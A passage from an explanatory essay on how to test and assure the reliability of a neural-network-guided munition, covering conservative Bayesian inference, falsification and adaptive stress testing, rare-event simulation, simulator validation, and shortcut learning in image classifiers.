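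Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only one or two beliefs they can defend, and the method reports the result for the least favourable prior compatible with those beliefs. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply it to autonomous vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They argue that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. They also find that limited prior knowledge can still support useful claims.

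A simple version for the munition works as follows. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure, before any flights, that the failure probability is at most 0.1%, and has no view about how the other 10% of their belief is distributed. The army wants to be 95% sure that the failure probability is at most 1%. The least favourable prior makes the good case as bad as it can be, at exactly 0.1%, and puts the bad case just above 1%, where it is hardest to detect. After n flights without a mistake:

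confidence ≥ 0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

This reaches 95% after 83 flights. The number depends heavily on the assessor's starting belief.

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% | Flights without a mistake needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The assessor in the last row already believed the conclusion. The method requires more flights than the classical formula for the first row because it gives a stronger kind of result, a probability that this weapon is good enough.

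The simple version is also fragile, because a single mistaken engagement reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. The assessor's stated belief is compatible with a prior in which the good case is a weapon that never fails, and one failure would rule that case out. Assessors can prevent this by stating more about the good case, such as the lowest failure probability they believe such a weapon could have, but they need grounds for that too. The calculation above also assumes independent flights, though *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that conservative methods can do without this assumption.

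For a neural network, the hard part is justifying a prior confidence of 90%. One possible ground is the manufacturer's record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no view of a development method and then sees it succeed n times out of n:

expected chance that the next product succeeds = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

A manufacturer would need eight successes in a row to reach 90%. Each success would have to be a network known to have a failure probability of at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 flights per network to establish from trials alone. The earlier networks would also have to be similar enough to the new one for their record to count, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products.

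An earlier version of the same munition might offer better grounds for a strong prior if it had a long record and engineers could show that the new version was no worse. That is easier to argue for a redesigned fin than for a retrained network. Tests of the network on stored pictures could also contribute, as long as they were independent of its training and of the flights. Knowing which features the network relies on could help too. An assessor with good evidence that it responds to the gun barrel, and not to any warm engine, could defend a stronger prior and ask for fewer flights.

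## Searching for failures and estimating rare ones in simulation

Simulated flights are cheap, so testers can run far more of them than live flights, and they use them for two tasks. Falsification testing is a directed search for conditions in which a system breaks a stated requirement, and it succeeds if it finds a single case. Rare-event simulation estimates how often failures happen by sampling them more often than they would occur in use, then correcting for the oversampling. With falsification testing alone, testers might find that the munition sometimes dives at tractors without learning whether it does so on one mission in ten or one in a million.

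*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds a third task, finding the most likely failure according to a probabilistic model of the conditions. It links falsification to discovering unknown kinds of failure, and probability estimates to acceptance and certification. A legal reviewer can use a failure found by a search as grounds for restricting where commanders may launch the weapon, while the decision to approve the weapon at all depends more on how often it fails.

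### A requirement, a score and a search

A falsification search needs a requirement that a computer can check. Suppose the munition attacks when its network's confidence that an object is a howitzer reaches 0.80, and let c(t) be the highest such confidence at time t for any object that isn't a howitzer. The requirement is that c(t) stays below 0.80 for the whole flight. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time, expresses this as G(c(t) < 0.80), where G means "always". The simulator records what every object in the scene is, so nobody has to label the images.

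A plain pass or fail would give the search no guidance until it happened to hit a failure. The program therefore scores each run by how close it came to breaking the requirement:

score = smallest value of 0.80 − c(t) during the flight

The munition met the requirement if the score is above zero and failed it otherwise. An optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest score, then picks the conditions for the next run. In this invented example, it varies the light and the position of a tractor with a front loader, a pair of arms that can lift a bucket or a fork.

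| Run | Sun above horizon | Camera's angle to the tractor | Loader | Highest confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50° | 90° (side) | Lowered | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 10° | 90° | Lowered | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 10° | 90° | Raised | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 10° | 60° | Raised | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 6° | 60° | Raised | 0.83 | −0.03 |

The fifth run is a failure. A real search would need many more runs, because most changes would raise the score or hardly affect it. Testers would then vary the conditions of the failed run to see when else the failure occurs. If it occurs whenever the sun is lower than about 8°, the manual could forbid launches over farmland within an hour of sunrise or sunset.

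The search did not use the network's weights, so it works equally well on a network that nobody understands. But the search can only vary what the simulator contains, so it could not have found this failure if the simulator's makers had left out front loaders.

Optimisers differ in how they choose the next run. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict where failures lie. This is useful when each simulation takes a long time.

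### Adaptive stress testing

A search for the lowest score may find a scene that no army will ever meet, such as a burning tractor lying on its roof. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, look for the most likely route to a failure instead. They treat the search as a game in which a learning program chooses disturbances at each moment, such as a gust of wind or another pilot's turn. The program collects points as follows:

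- At each step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so improbable disturbances cost more.
- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed bonus.
- If the run ends without one, it loses points in proportion to how far the run was from a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. With a large enough bonus, the program first learns to cause failures and then improves its total by finding more probable ways to cause them.

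Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They had only a compiled program and couldn't see its internal state. Their search controlled the random numbers that determined how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. They defined a near-collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

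The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Plain random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond, so the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and none of them moved out of the way. The developers already knew about the conflicting messages and were working on the problem. This is good evidence that the search can find real design faults without examining the system's internal workings.

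The search was designed to cause near-collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a separate set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. Treating a search result as a probability could therefore produce an error of a factor of a thousand.

Lee and colleagues also ran two systems side by side and searched for cases in which only one failed. In 2,700 pairs of simulations, they found 10 starting positions from which ACAS X had a near-collision and the older system did not, and 22 from which the reverse happened. An army could use the same method to look for mistakes that a retrained network makes but its predecessor didn't.

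The original method searched a tree of possible choices. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose, found failures that were more likely to occur, and used less computation, than the tree search did.

### Searching when the sensor is a camera

ACAS X receives a few numbers, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft. A camera produces pictures, and there are too many possible pictures to test them all. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) give the number of possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels as 256^(1000 × 600 × 3). Nearly all of these would look like noise.

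Their answer is to work out when the network's output matters before testing the network. They simulated an emergency braking system that uses radar for obstacles within 30 metres and a camera with a neural network for those further away. The requirement was that the car never hits the stationary car ahead of it. The search had five steps:

1. Simulate the car at many speeds and starting distances with an imaginary network that is always right.
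2. Repeat this with an imaginary network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations of speed and distance that are safe in step 1 and end in a crash in step 2. Only there can the real network's mistakes cause a crash.
4. Test the real network on pictures that fit those combinations, varying only the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness.
5. Put the pictures that the network gets wrong back into the full simulation and see whether the car crashes.

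AlexNet, an image classifier, tended to miss a car in the middle of the road. When the approaching car started 40 metres away at 25 miles per hour, this mistake led to a crash. When it started 45 metres away at the same speed, it stopped in time. In another crash scene, Dreossi and colleagues moved the other car to the side of the road, and AlexNet recognised it and there was no crash. A second classifier, Inception-v3, made an odd mistake at under 5 metres, but this had no effect because the system relies on radar at that distance.

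They also trained a network to recognise cows on the road, and it was right on 95% of its validation pictures. The search found a group of pictures that the network got wrong, and most of them made the simulated car hit the cow. A buyer given only the accuracy figure would not have known which pictures those were or whether the errors caused collisions.

Some of the munition's mistakes are harmless too. Suppose it attacks only if its network reports a howitzer in ten consecutive frames as it approaches. A single false alarm at 3 km then doesn't trigger an attack, so testers can concentrate on objects that the network might mistake for a howitzer throughout the approach. Likewise, if the network misses a howitzer at 3 km but detects it at 1 km, the mission can still succeed.

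### When a search finds nothing

In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near-collision was impossible or their search had missed one. Such searches generally can't prove that no failure exists. The rule of three doesn't apply to them either, because it requires randomly drawn flights, and the optimiser chooses each run based on earlier ones.

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of reliability when the search is good at finding faults that exist. Testers can measure how good it is by planting faults. They might train 20 copies of the network, each to make a different mistake, such as attacking tractors with white roofs, and run the search on each copy. If the search finds 18 of the mistakes, finding none in the real network is some evidence that it is reliable, but if the search finds only three, that evidence is very weak. Planted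 faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so a high count is encouraging but doesn't prove that the search would find natural faults.

Random sampling that finds no failures can also give a false sense of security. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested software for driverless lorries. They simulated another vehicle pulling into the lorry's lane and added random errors to the position the lorry perceived. The software had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. By the rule of three, that rules out only collision rates above about 0.15% under those conditions.

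Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, produced nine collisions in 300 runs. The lorry could have braked hard enough to avoid five of them, but not the other four. The second method's collisions required much less improbable errors than those from adaptive stress testing, so they are arguably the more useful finding.

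Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing can keep finding the same kind of failure. Anyone who reports that a search found 280 failures should therefore also state how many kinds there were. If all 280 involve a raised loader in low sun, engineers who correct that mistake still don't know whether the network also attacks ambulances.

### Why plain sampling takes ten million runs

Suppose an army wants to estimate a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, perhaps because it plans to fire many thousands of munitions. With plain sampling, testers draw N simulated missions from the assumed conditions of use and count the failures. If the failure probability is p, they will see about Np failures, give or take √(Np). The relative error is therefore about:

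√(Np) / Np = 1 / √(Np)

To estimate a failure probability p with a relative error of 10%, testers need to observe about 100 failures. If p = 10^-5, that takes about 100 / 10^-5 = 10^7 runs. At ten seconds a run, one computer would need more than three years, and testers would have to start again after a significant change to the network.

Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing missions from a different distribution, in which failures are more common. Call the assumed probability of a mission x in use p₀(x), and the probability with which testers draw it q(x). Each failure then counts with a weight of p₀(x) / q(x):

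estimate = (1/N) × sum of p₀(x) / q(x) over the runs that fail

The weight cancels out the extra sampling. If testers sample a kind of mission 1,000 times as often as it would occur in real use, each failure in those missions counts as one thousandth of a failure.

Suppose the munition in the invented search meets a tractor with a raised loader in low sun on one mission in 10,000, mistakenly attacks it on 10% of those missions, and makes no other mistakes. The true failure probability is 0.0001 × 0.1 = 10^-5. Testers simulate 2,000 missions and include such a tractor in low sun in half of them. They see about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 10^-5, with a relative error of about 10%. Simulating missions at their true frequencies would take about ten million runs to reach the same relative error.

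This worked because the testers already knew where the failures were. Suppose the network also attacks tractors covered in fresh snow, which the munition meets on one mission in 1,000, and that it attacks these 10% of the time too. The true failure probability is now eleven times higher, at 1.1 in 10,000. But the 2,000 runs will contain only about one snowy tractor, so there is a 90% chance that they include no attack on one. The testers would then still report about 1 in 100,000, with a margin of error that looked as good as before. If the runs did include one such attack, its weight of about 2 would push the estimate to around 1 in 1,000. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but a reviewer sees the result of only one.

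Most practical methods learn q as they go. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of simulations, keeps the most dangerous ones (say the worst 1%), shifts the sampling distribution towards them, and repeats. It can overlook a failure that lies far from those it finds first. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) demonstrates this on a mathematical example with three separate failure regions. One existing method missed the third region and gave clearly biased estimates, compared with 100 million plain samples. The paper's proposed remedy includes a sampling distribution that makes distant conditions more likely to be sampled.

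### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting, which engineers also call subset simulation, doesn't require knowing where the failures are. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains that the method replaces one rare event with a series of nested events, each fairly common once the previous one has happened. For the munition, the events could be that the network's confidence in some wrong object exceeds 0.45, then 0.58, 0.68 and 0.75, and then reaches 0.80.

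Testers first simulate a batch of missions from the assumed conditions and set the first level so that a tenth of them exceed it. They make new missions by slightly changing the ones that did, for instance by lowering the sun by a degree. A rule for accepting or rejecting changes keeps the missions in proportion to how often they would occur in use, and testers discard any change that takes a mission back below the level. They then set the next level in the same way. With five levels that each have a conditional probability of 0.1:

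p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-5

Testers can calculate how many runs they need from the error at each level. With n independent runs, the squared relative error of one level is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × n) = 9/n. Over five levels, the squared errors add up to about 45/n. For a total relative error of 10%, 45/n must equal 0.01, so testers need 4,500 runs at each level, or 22,500 in all. If each run takes ten seconds, one computer would finish in under three days.

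That is the best case because it assumes the missions are independent, but the new missions are altered copies of old ones. If the resemblance triples the squared error at each level, testers need 67,500 runs, still about 150 times fewer than with plain sampling.

Splitting has its own weakness because it relies on confidence rising gradually towards a failure. A neural network's confidence may instead jump from 0.2 to 0.9 when a small detail changes, and the earlier levels would then not lead the testers towards that failure. Engineers often know whether stress builds up gradually in a mechanical part before it breaks, but they would have to test the munition's network to find out whether its confidence rises gradually before a failure.

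### Results from driverless vehicles

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a complete driving system. One version of the system steered with a neural network that used rendered camera images and laser scans. A photo-realistic simulator reproduced about 2 km of a Californian motorway, where the car drove among five others controlled by models trained on recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time left before a collision fell below a set threshold.

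For the version without a camera, the cross-entropy method estimated the probability of the rarest event at about 2.0 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.9, from 100,000 runs. Plain sampling with the same number of runs gave the same estimate with a standard error of 1.4. A much larger plain sample of 1.3 million runs gave 1.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.3. The cross-entropy method's gain in precision was modest, and it disappeared at the least rare threshold tabulated. The comparison also excludes the 100 rounds of 5,000 runs used to learn the sampling distribution.

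For the camera version, the method produced dangerous scenes up to 18 times as often as plain sampling. From 50,000 runs each, the method estimated the rarest event at 5.9 in 100,000, with a standard error of 1.8, and plain sampling estimated it at 11.3 in 100,000, with a standard error of 4.6. Those errors are about 31% and 41% of the estimates, so the method's estimate was only somewhat more precise despite the many more dangerous scenes. Under the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed the car in and those behind it drove 20% faster, which is useful for engineers to know regardless of the gain in precision.

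Five years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), reported much larger gains. They trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations, and corrected for this so that the estimated crash rate stayed unbiased. Most moments in traffic are uneventful and add almost nothing to the training, so the team removed them and kept the critical ones. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), this is why test vehicles can encounter more rare events in less time.

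Feng and colleagues found that their method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less testing than driving in normal traffic. They also drove a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks while simulated vehicles surrounded it. An army could copy this by flying the munition's camera over real fields and adding simulated vehicles to the picture. The network would respond to real background and camera motion, but the tractors would still be computer graphics.

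More recent work estimates the probabilities of much rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model acting as an agent will produce a rare sequence of actions. It tests more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, and checks each estimated probability against an independent estimate. The randomness in that study comes from the language model's own choices, and the model assigns a probability to every word it might produce, so the distribution p₀ is known exactly. Somebody has to guess p₀ for the munition, however, because the randomness there comes from weather, farmers and the enemy.

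### An estimate for the simulator

The main objection to rare-event simulation is that the result describes the simulator and its assumed conditions. O'Kelly and colleagues accept this for their own estimates, which they consider meaningful only to the extent that people can estimate how traffic normally behaves. They had recordings of real traffic to work from, whereas an army has no comparable data for its next war.

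The estimated failure probability depends directly on the assumed conditions. If the munition meets a raised loader in low sun on one mission in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the probability is ten times higher. Testers can recalculate the estimate for each kind of war they consider by putting the new p₀ into the weights. They don't need new simulations if the original runs included enough of the conditions that matter in each war.

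More runs or better statistics don't remove the objection. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees bound the sampling error, but they don't show whether the simulator includes the kinds of tractors the weapon would encounter.

Warner and colleagues use a specification of how large sensor errors may be, so they do not need to know the true distribution of the errors. The typical lengthwise error in the specification is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation. This is reasonable for errors in position, but a similar limit is much harder to write for pictures, because a large change in brightness may not affect the network at all while a small change in the shape of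 a shadow does.

Errors that persist over time are another difficulty. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different moments are independent. Suppose the network mistakes a certain tractor for a howitzer in 10% of frames, and the munition attacks after the network identifies a howitzer in ten frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, the probability that the network would be wrong in any given run of ten would be 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if the light causes an error in the first, the network will probably be wrong about the next nine as well. The true probability could be close to 10%.

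Even a well-studied simulator can leave out something important. The ACAS X simulator did not include the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore thought that some of the sudden manoeuvres in their results were even rarer in reality than in the simulation. They could infer this because they understood how pilots use the alerts.

Nobody has that kind of understanding for the munition's camera. An infrared simulator has to calculate how warm each surface is, how the air changes the radiation and how the camera turns it into pixels, and it will get all of these slightly wrong. Whether the errors matter depends on which features the network uses, which its engineers don't know. The network's opacity therefore makes both the network and the simulator harder to validate.

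Mital and colleagues found that a network confused SUVs and armoured carriers less often when they trained it on generated pictures with more realistic graphics. Details of the graphics can therefore change the error that a legal reviewer would care about most. The result concerns training, so it doesn't measure how well a simulated test predicts a real one.

### Checking the simulator against the range

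Testers can measure the gap between a simulator and reality using pairs of real and simulated pictures. They park vehicles on a range, record them with the munition's camera, and rebuild the scene in the simulator from measured positions, temperatures and weather. Then they run the network on both versions. They should compare the network's outputs, because two pictures that look the same to a person can still produce different outputs.

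Comparing real scenes with their simulated versions isn't enough to support a claim of a very small failure probability. If testers compare 3,000 independent pairs and the network makes the same decision on both versions every time, they can rule out a disagreement rate above about 0.1%. That is still a hundred times the failure probability of 1 in 100,000 that they want to claim, so a simulator could pass this test and miss nearly all of the real failures.

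Checking the simulator where it predicts failures is more efficient. The estimate in the tractor example is how often the munition meets a raised loader in low sun (one mission in 10,000) multiplied by how often it then attacks (10%). Testers can check the second number live by parking a tractor with a raised loader on the range and flying the munition past it 100 times on different evenings. If the simulator is right, they will see about 10 attempted attacks. If they see 30, they should triple the estimate. The first number has to come from weather records and knowledge of farming, and in a war it may also depend on whether the enemy has noticed the weakness.

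Defenders of simulation also have the simpler reply that testers can replay a simulated failure live. If it happens again, nobody needs to trust the simulator or its assumed distribution. The search only has to suggest where to look, and O'Kelly and colleagues note that their method still finds dangerous scenes efficiently when the distribution is wrong. Testers can then stage the tractor, the loader and the evening sun, and recover the aircraft before it dives.

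This reply is convincing for falsification. A single live attack on a tractor shows that the munition can break its requirement, even if the simulator's graphics are unrealistic. If the failure doesn't recur in live testing, testers have learned less, because the simulator may be wrong or they may not have reproduced the conditions closely enough. The network might fail with the sun at 6° but not at 9°, so testers should try a range of conditions around the simulated one before dismissing the failure.

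Replays don't help with failures that the simulator can't produce, because nobody will think of staging them. Live flights with randomly chosen routes and times of day offer the best chance of finding those failures. If the munition makes an unexpected mistake on one, testers should rebuild the scene in the simulator and run the network on it. If the simulated munition doesn't repeat the mistake, the simulator is missing something, and nobody should rely on its probability estimates until engineers have found out what.

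## Shortcut learning and models that score alike but work differently

A long record of correct answers on real pictures does not show what the network responded to. If the howitzers in those pictures share some other feature, the network may have learned to recognise that feature instead. It will then misjudge howitzers that lack the feature and other objects that have it, and the test record may contain no sign of the problem. This is the best argument for wanting to know how a network works as well as how it scores, and it is an objection to P2, the step from good trials to a prediction.

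### How training produces shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. The word also commonly refers to the feature the rule relies on. The paper's simplest example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to sort by location instead of shape.

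The munition's network could acquire a shortcut in much the same way. Suppose engineers photograph howitzers and tractors on an army range. Crews drive the howitzers into place over soft ground, so 98% of the howitzer pictures show churned earth. The tractors stand on grass, and only 2% of their pictures show churned earth. The gun barrel is visible in 60% of the howitzer pictures, and something resembling it appears in 1% of the tractor pictures. In the toy classifier described earlier, training makes each weight proportional to the difference between a feature's averages for the two types:

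churned earth: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96

gun barrel: 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59

The classifier therefore gives the ground more weight than the gun.

A real network has no such list of features, but Geirhos and colleagues give reasons to expect a similar result. Training favours any feature that separates the classes in the data, whether or not it belongs to the object. With the usual error measure, learning tends to stop once a simple predictor works, and standard training procedures also favour simple functions. Adding more pictures rarely helps, because they usually contain the same correlations.

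If engineers randomly hold out a test set from the same pictures, it will have about the same 98% and 2%. With equal numbers of howitzers and tractors, a network that responded only to churned earth would score 98%. Over farmland in autumn, it would report a howitzer almost every time it passed a tractor in a ploughed field. More test pictures from the same range would only make the 98% estimate more precise.

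*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigates a popular story that makes the same point about tanks, and concludes that it probably never happened. In the story, researchers train a network to find tanks among trees, but it fails on new pictures because they had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty woods on a cloudy one. In some versions, the difference is the time of day. *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version from a paper that itself calls the story a legend and gives no source. The story has no value as evidence about weapons, but well-documented cases can be used instead.

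### Source tags and X-ray markers

Researchers often call a model that uses shortcuts a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that the horse was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when it couldn't see the face.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. Saliency maps showed that the neural network responded mainly to the horse and rider, while the older classifier responded mainly to the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in that corner naming the picture's source. The older classifier no longer recognised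 the horse when the researchers cut the tag out, and its answer for a picture of a Ferrari changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted the tag in. The tags had gone unnoticed for years in a widely used benchmark.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a more serious example, because developers hoped hospitals would use the models. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on chest X-rays as many published studies had. They took 408 X-rays of infected patients from publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict infection perfectly. They also built a second data set from hospitals in one Spanish region and tested each network on both.

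DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random infected patient's X-ray above a random uninfected patient's. Guessing gives 0.5. Their networks scored above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the data sets they were trained on, but only 0.76 and 0.70 when each was tested on the other data set, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The gap remained when the team tried simpler models, and when they counted a patient as infected only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

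Saliency maps highlighted the markers that radiographers put on X-rays to show left and right, which differed in style between the sources. The team then swapped the markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. The network's predicted chance that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping a random patch of the same size had a larger effect in only 4 of 1,000 tries. The test used a single pair of X-rays, but the result is hard to explain unless the network was using the marker.

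*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) provides a simple way to estimate how much a shortcut could contribute to a score. A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A trivial model that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861 on the held-out X-rays from the first two systems. Most of the network's advantage over guessing on those X-rays could therefore be achieved without using the images.

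Better data can prevent much of this. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes a network trained on carefully selected X-rays from one site. Its AUC was 0.82 at that site and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside collections. A reviewer who saw only the 0.82 from the first site would have preferred a model that scored 0.99, though that model might well have been worse.

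### The ground around the vehicle

The radar pictures behind the 99.55% score described earlier come from MSTAR, which covers ten military vehicle types and has been the field's main benchmark for more than 25 years. The ground in the pictures is all flat grassland, with no deliberate clue to the vehicle type, but the height, density and moisture of the grass can change how it reflects radar. If the ground differed a little from one vehicle type to the next, a network could learn the difference.

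Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much eight networks used it. SAR, or synthetic aperture radar, is a type of radar that produces pictures of the ground. They divided each picture into the target (T), its radar shadow (S) and the surrounding clutter (C), and replaced some of these regions with noise. Let v be the network's score for the correct type when only the listed regions are visible. The clutter's contribution is its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the score rises when the clutter becomes visible:

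contribution of C = ⅓[v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(T,C) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,S,C) − v(T,S)]

The eight networks scored between 93% and 98% on the test pictures. The clutter accounted for 27% to 50% of the total contribution, and in four of the networks it contributed more than the vehicle did. The team traced part of the clutter's contribution to brightness, because each vehicle type had a similar ratio of target to clutter brightness in the training and test pictures. When they randomised that ratio, the networks used the clutter less, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

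The networks tested this way had never seen pictures with regions of noise, so their scores may partly reflect how odd the pictures were. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoided this problem by training separate networks on whole pictures, pictures with the vehicle blanked out, and pictures with everything else blanked out. Shaya also used a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

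| Test pictures | Whole picture | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In MSTAR, a narrow frame of ground at the edge of the picture was enough to identify the vehicle type almost three times out of four. This doesn't prove that a network trained on whole pictures relies on the ground, since it may not need to. The last row is better evidence that it does, because removing the background improved accuracy in new scenes by 8 percentage points. But even the networks that saw only vehicles fell to 30.8% accuracy there, so the background accounts for only a small part of the loss, and the rest is a more general effect of new conditions.

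Shaya also found a shortcut that involves the radar angle rather than the ground. In one experiment, 30 vehicle types had training pictures taken by radar at 15 and 60 degrees above the horizontal, and the other ten had pictures only from 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, the networks identified those ten types correctly 9.0% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their pictures to one of the other 30 types. When no type had training pictures at 60 degrees, the networks identified the ten types correctly 22.4% of the time. Shaya's explanation is that the look of a steep angle had become a clue to the vehicle type. An army could easily create the same problem by collecting pictures of howitzers from every angle and pictures of a foreign ambulance only from the roadside.

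### Different networks with the same score

Training can produce many networks that fit the data equally well, and the test score does not determine which one engineers get. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Models that are equally good on held-out data can give very different results on stress tests, which deliberately change the conditions.

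In the range example, one network responds to the vehicle and is right 98% of the time wherever the vehicle stands, while the other responds only to churned earth.

| Picture | Share of test set | First network reports a howitzer | Second network reports a howitzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howitzer on churned earth | 49% | 98% | 100% |
| Howitzer on grass | 1% | 98% | 0% |
| Tractor on churned earth | 1% | 2% | 100% |
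| Tractor on grass | 49% | 2% | 0% |

Both networks score 98% on this test set. If the four kinds of picture were equally common, the first would still score 98% and the second would score 50%. A legal reviewer who saw only the 98% scores would have no grounds for preferring either network, although the second is unfit for use over farmland. The reviewer could choose between them if told that the second network responds to the ground.

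Real networks with similar scores can also rely on different parts of an image, though the differences are less stark. Li and colleagues found that one network scored 97.2% and drew 27% of its total contribution from clutter, while another scored 98.2% and drew 50% from it. A reviewer choosing by accuracy would have picked the second, which relied more on clutter. The two classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared both recognised horses well, but only one used the horse itself to do so.

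Networks can score alike but work differently even if engineers build them from the same instructions. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Alex DeGrave says that the same published directions can produce a range of models because training involves randomness, so his team made and audited hundreds of them. If a manufacturer retrains a munition's network on the same pictures and gets the same score, the new network may still make different mistakes.

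Shaya's results give little reason to expect larger and more broadly trained models to avoid shortcuts. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar pictures, scored 99.1% on MSTAR, the same as a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. When Shaya removed the vehicle and retrained both, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%. On the newer collection, SARATR-X scored 91.3% and the other network 90.8% on whole pictures, and 67.5% and 63.3% without the vehicle. Because this is one model with one training recipe, the results don't establish that radar pretraining generally makes shortcuts worse, but they are a reason not to assume that it removes them. Shaya also tried SARCLIP, a vision-language model for radar pictures, but without further training its features were much less accurate for recognising MSTAR vehicles than the fine-tuned networks.

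Defenders of P2 can reply that none of this would matter if testers drew their trials at random from the conditions of use. The network that responds to churned earth would then attack tractors in the trials as often as it would in war, and the failure count would include those attacks. That is correct, so shortcuts are dangerous mainly when the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures. But the reply depends on P3, and testers who can't sample a future war need another way to find shortcuts.

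### Tests that break the correlation

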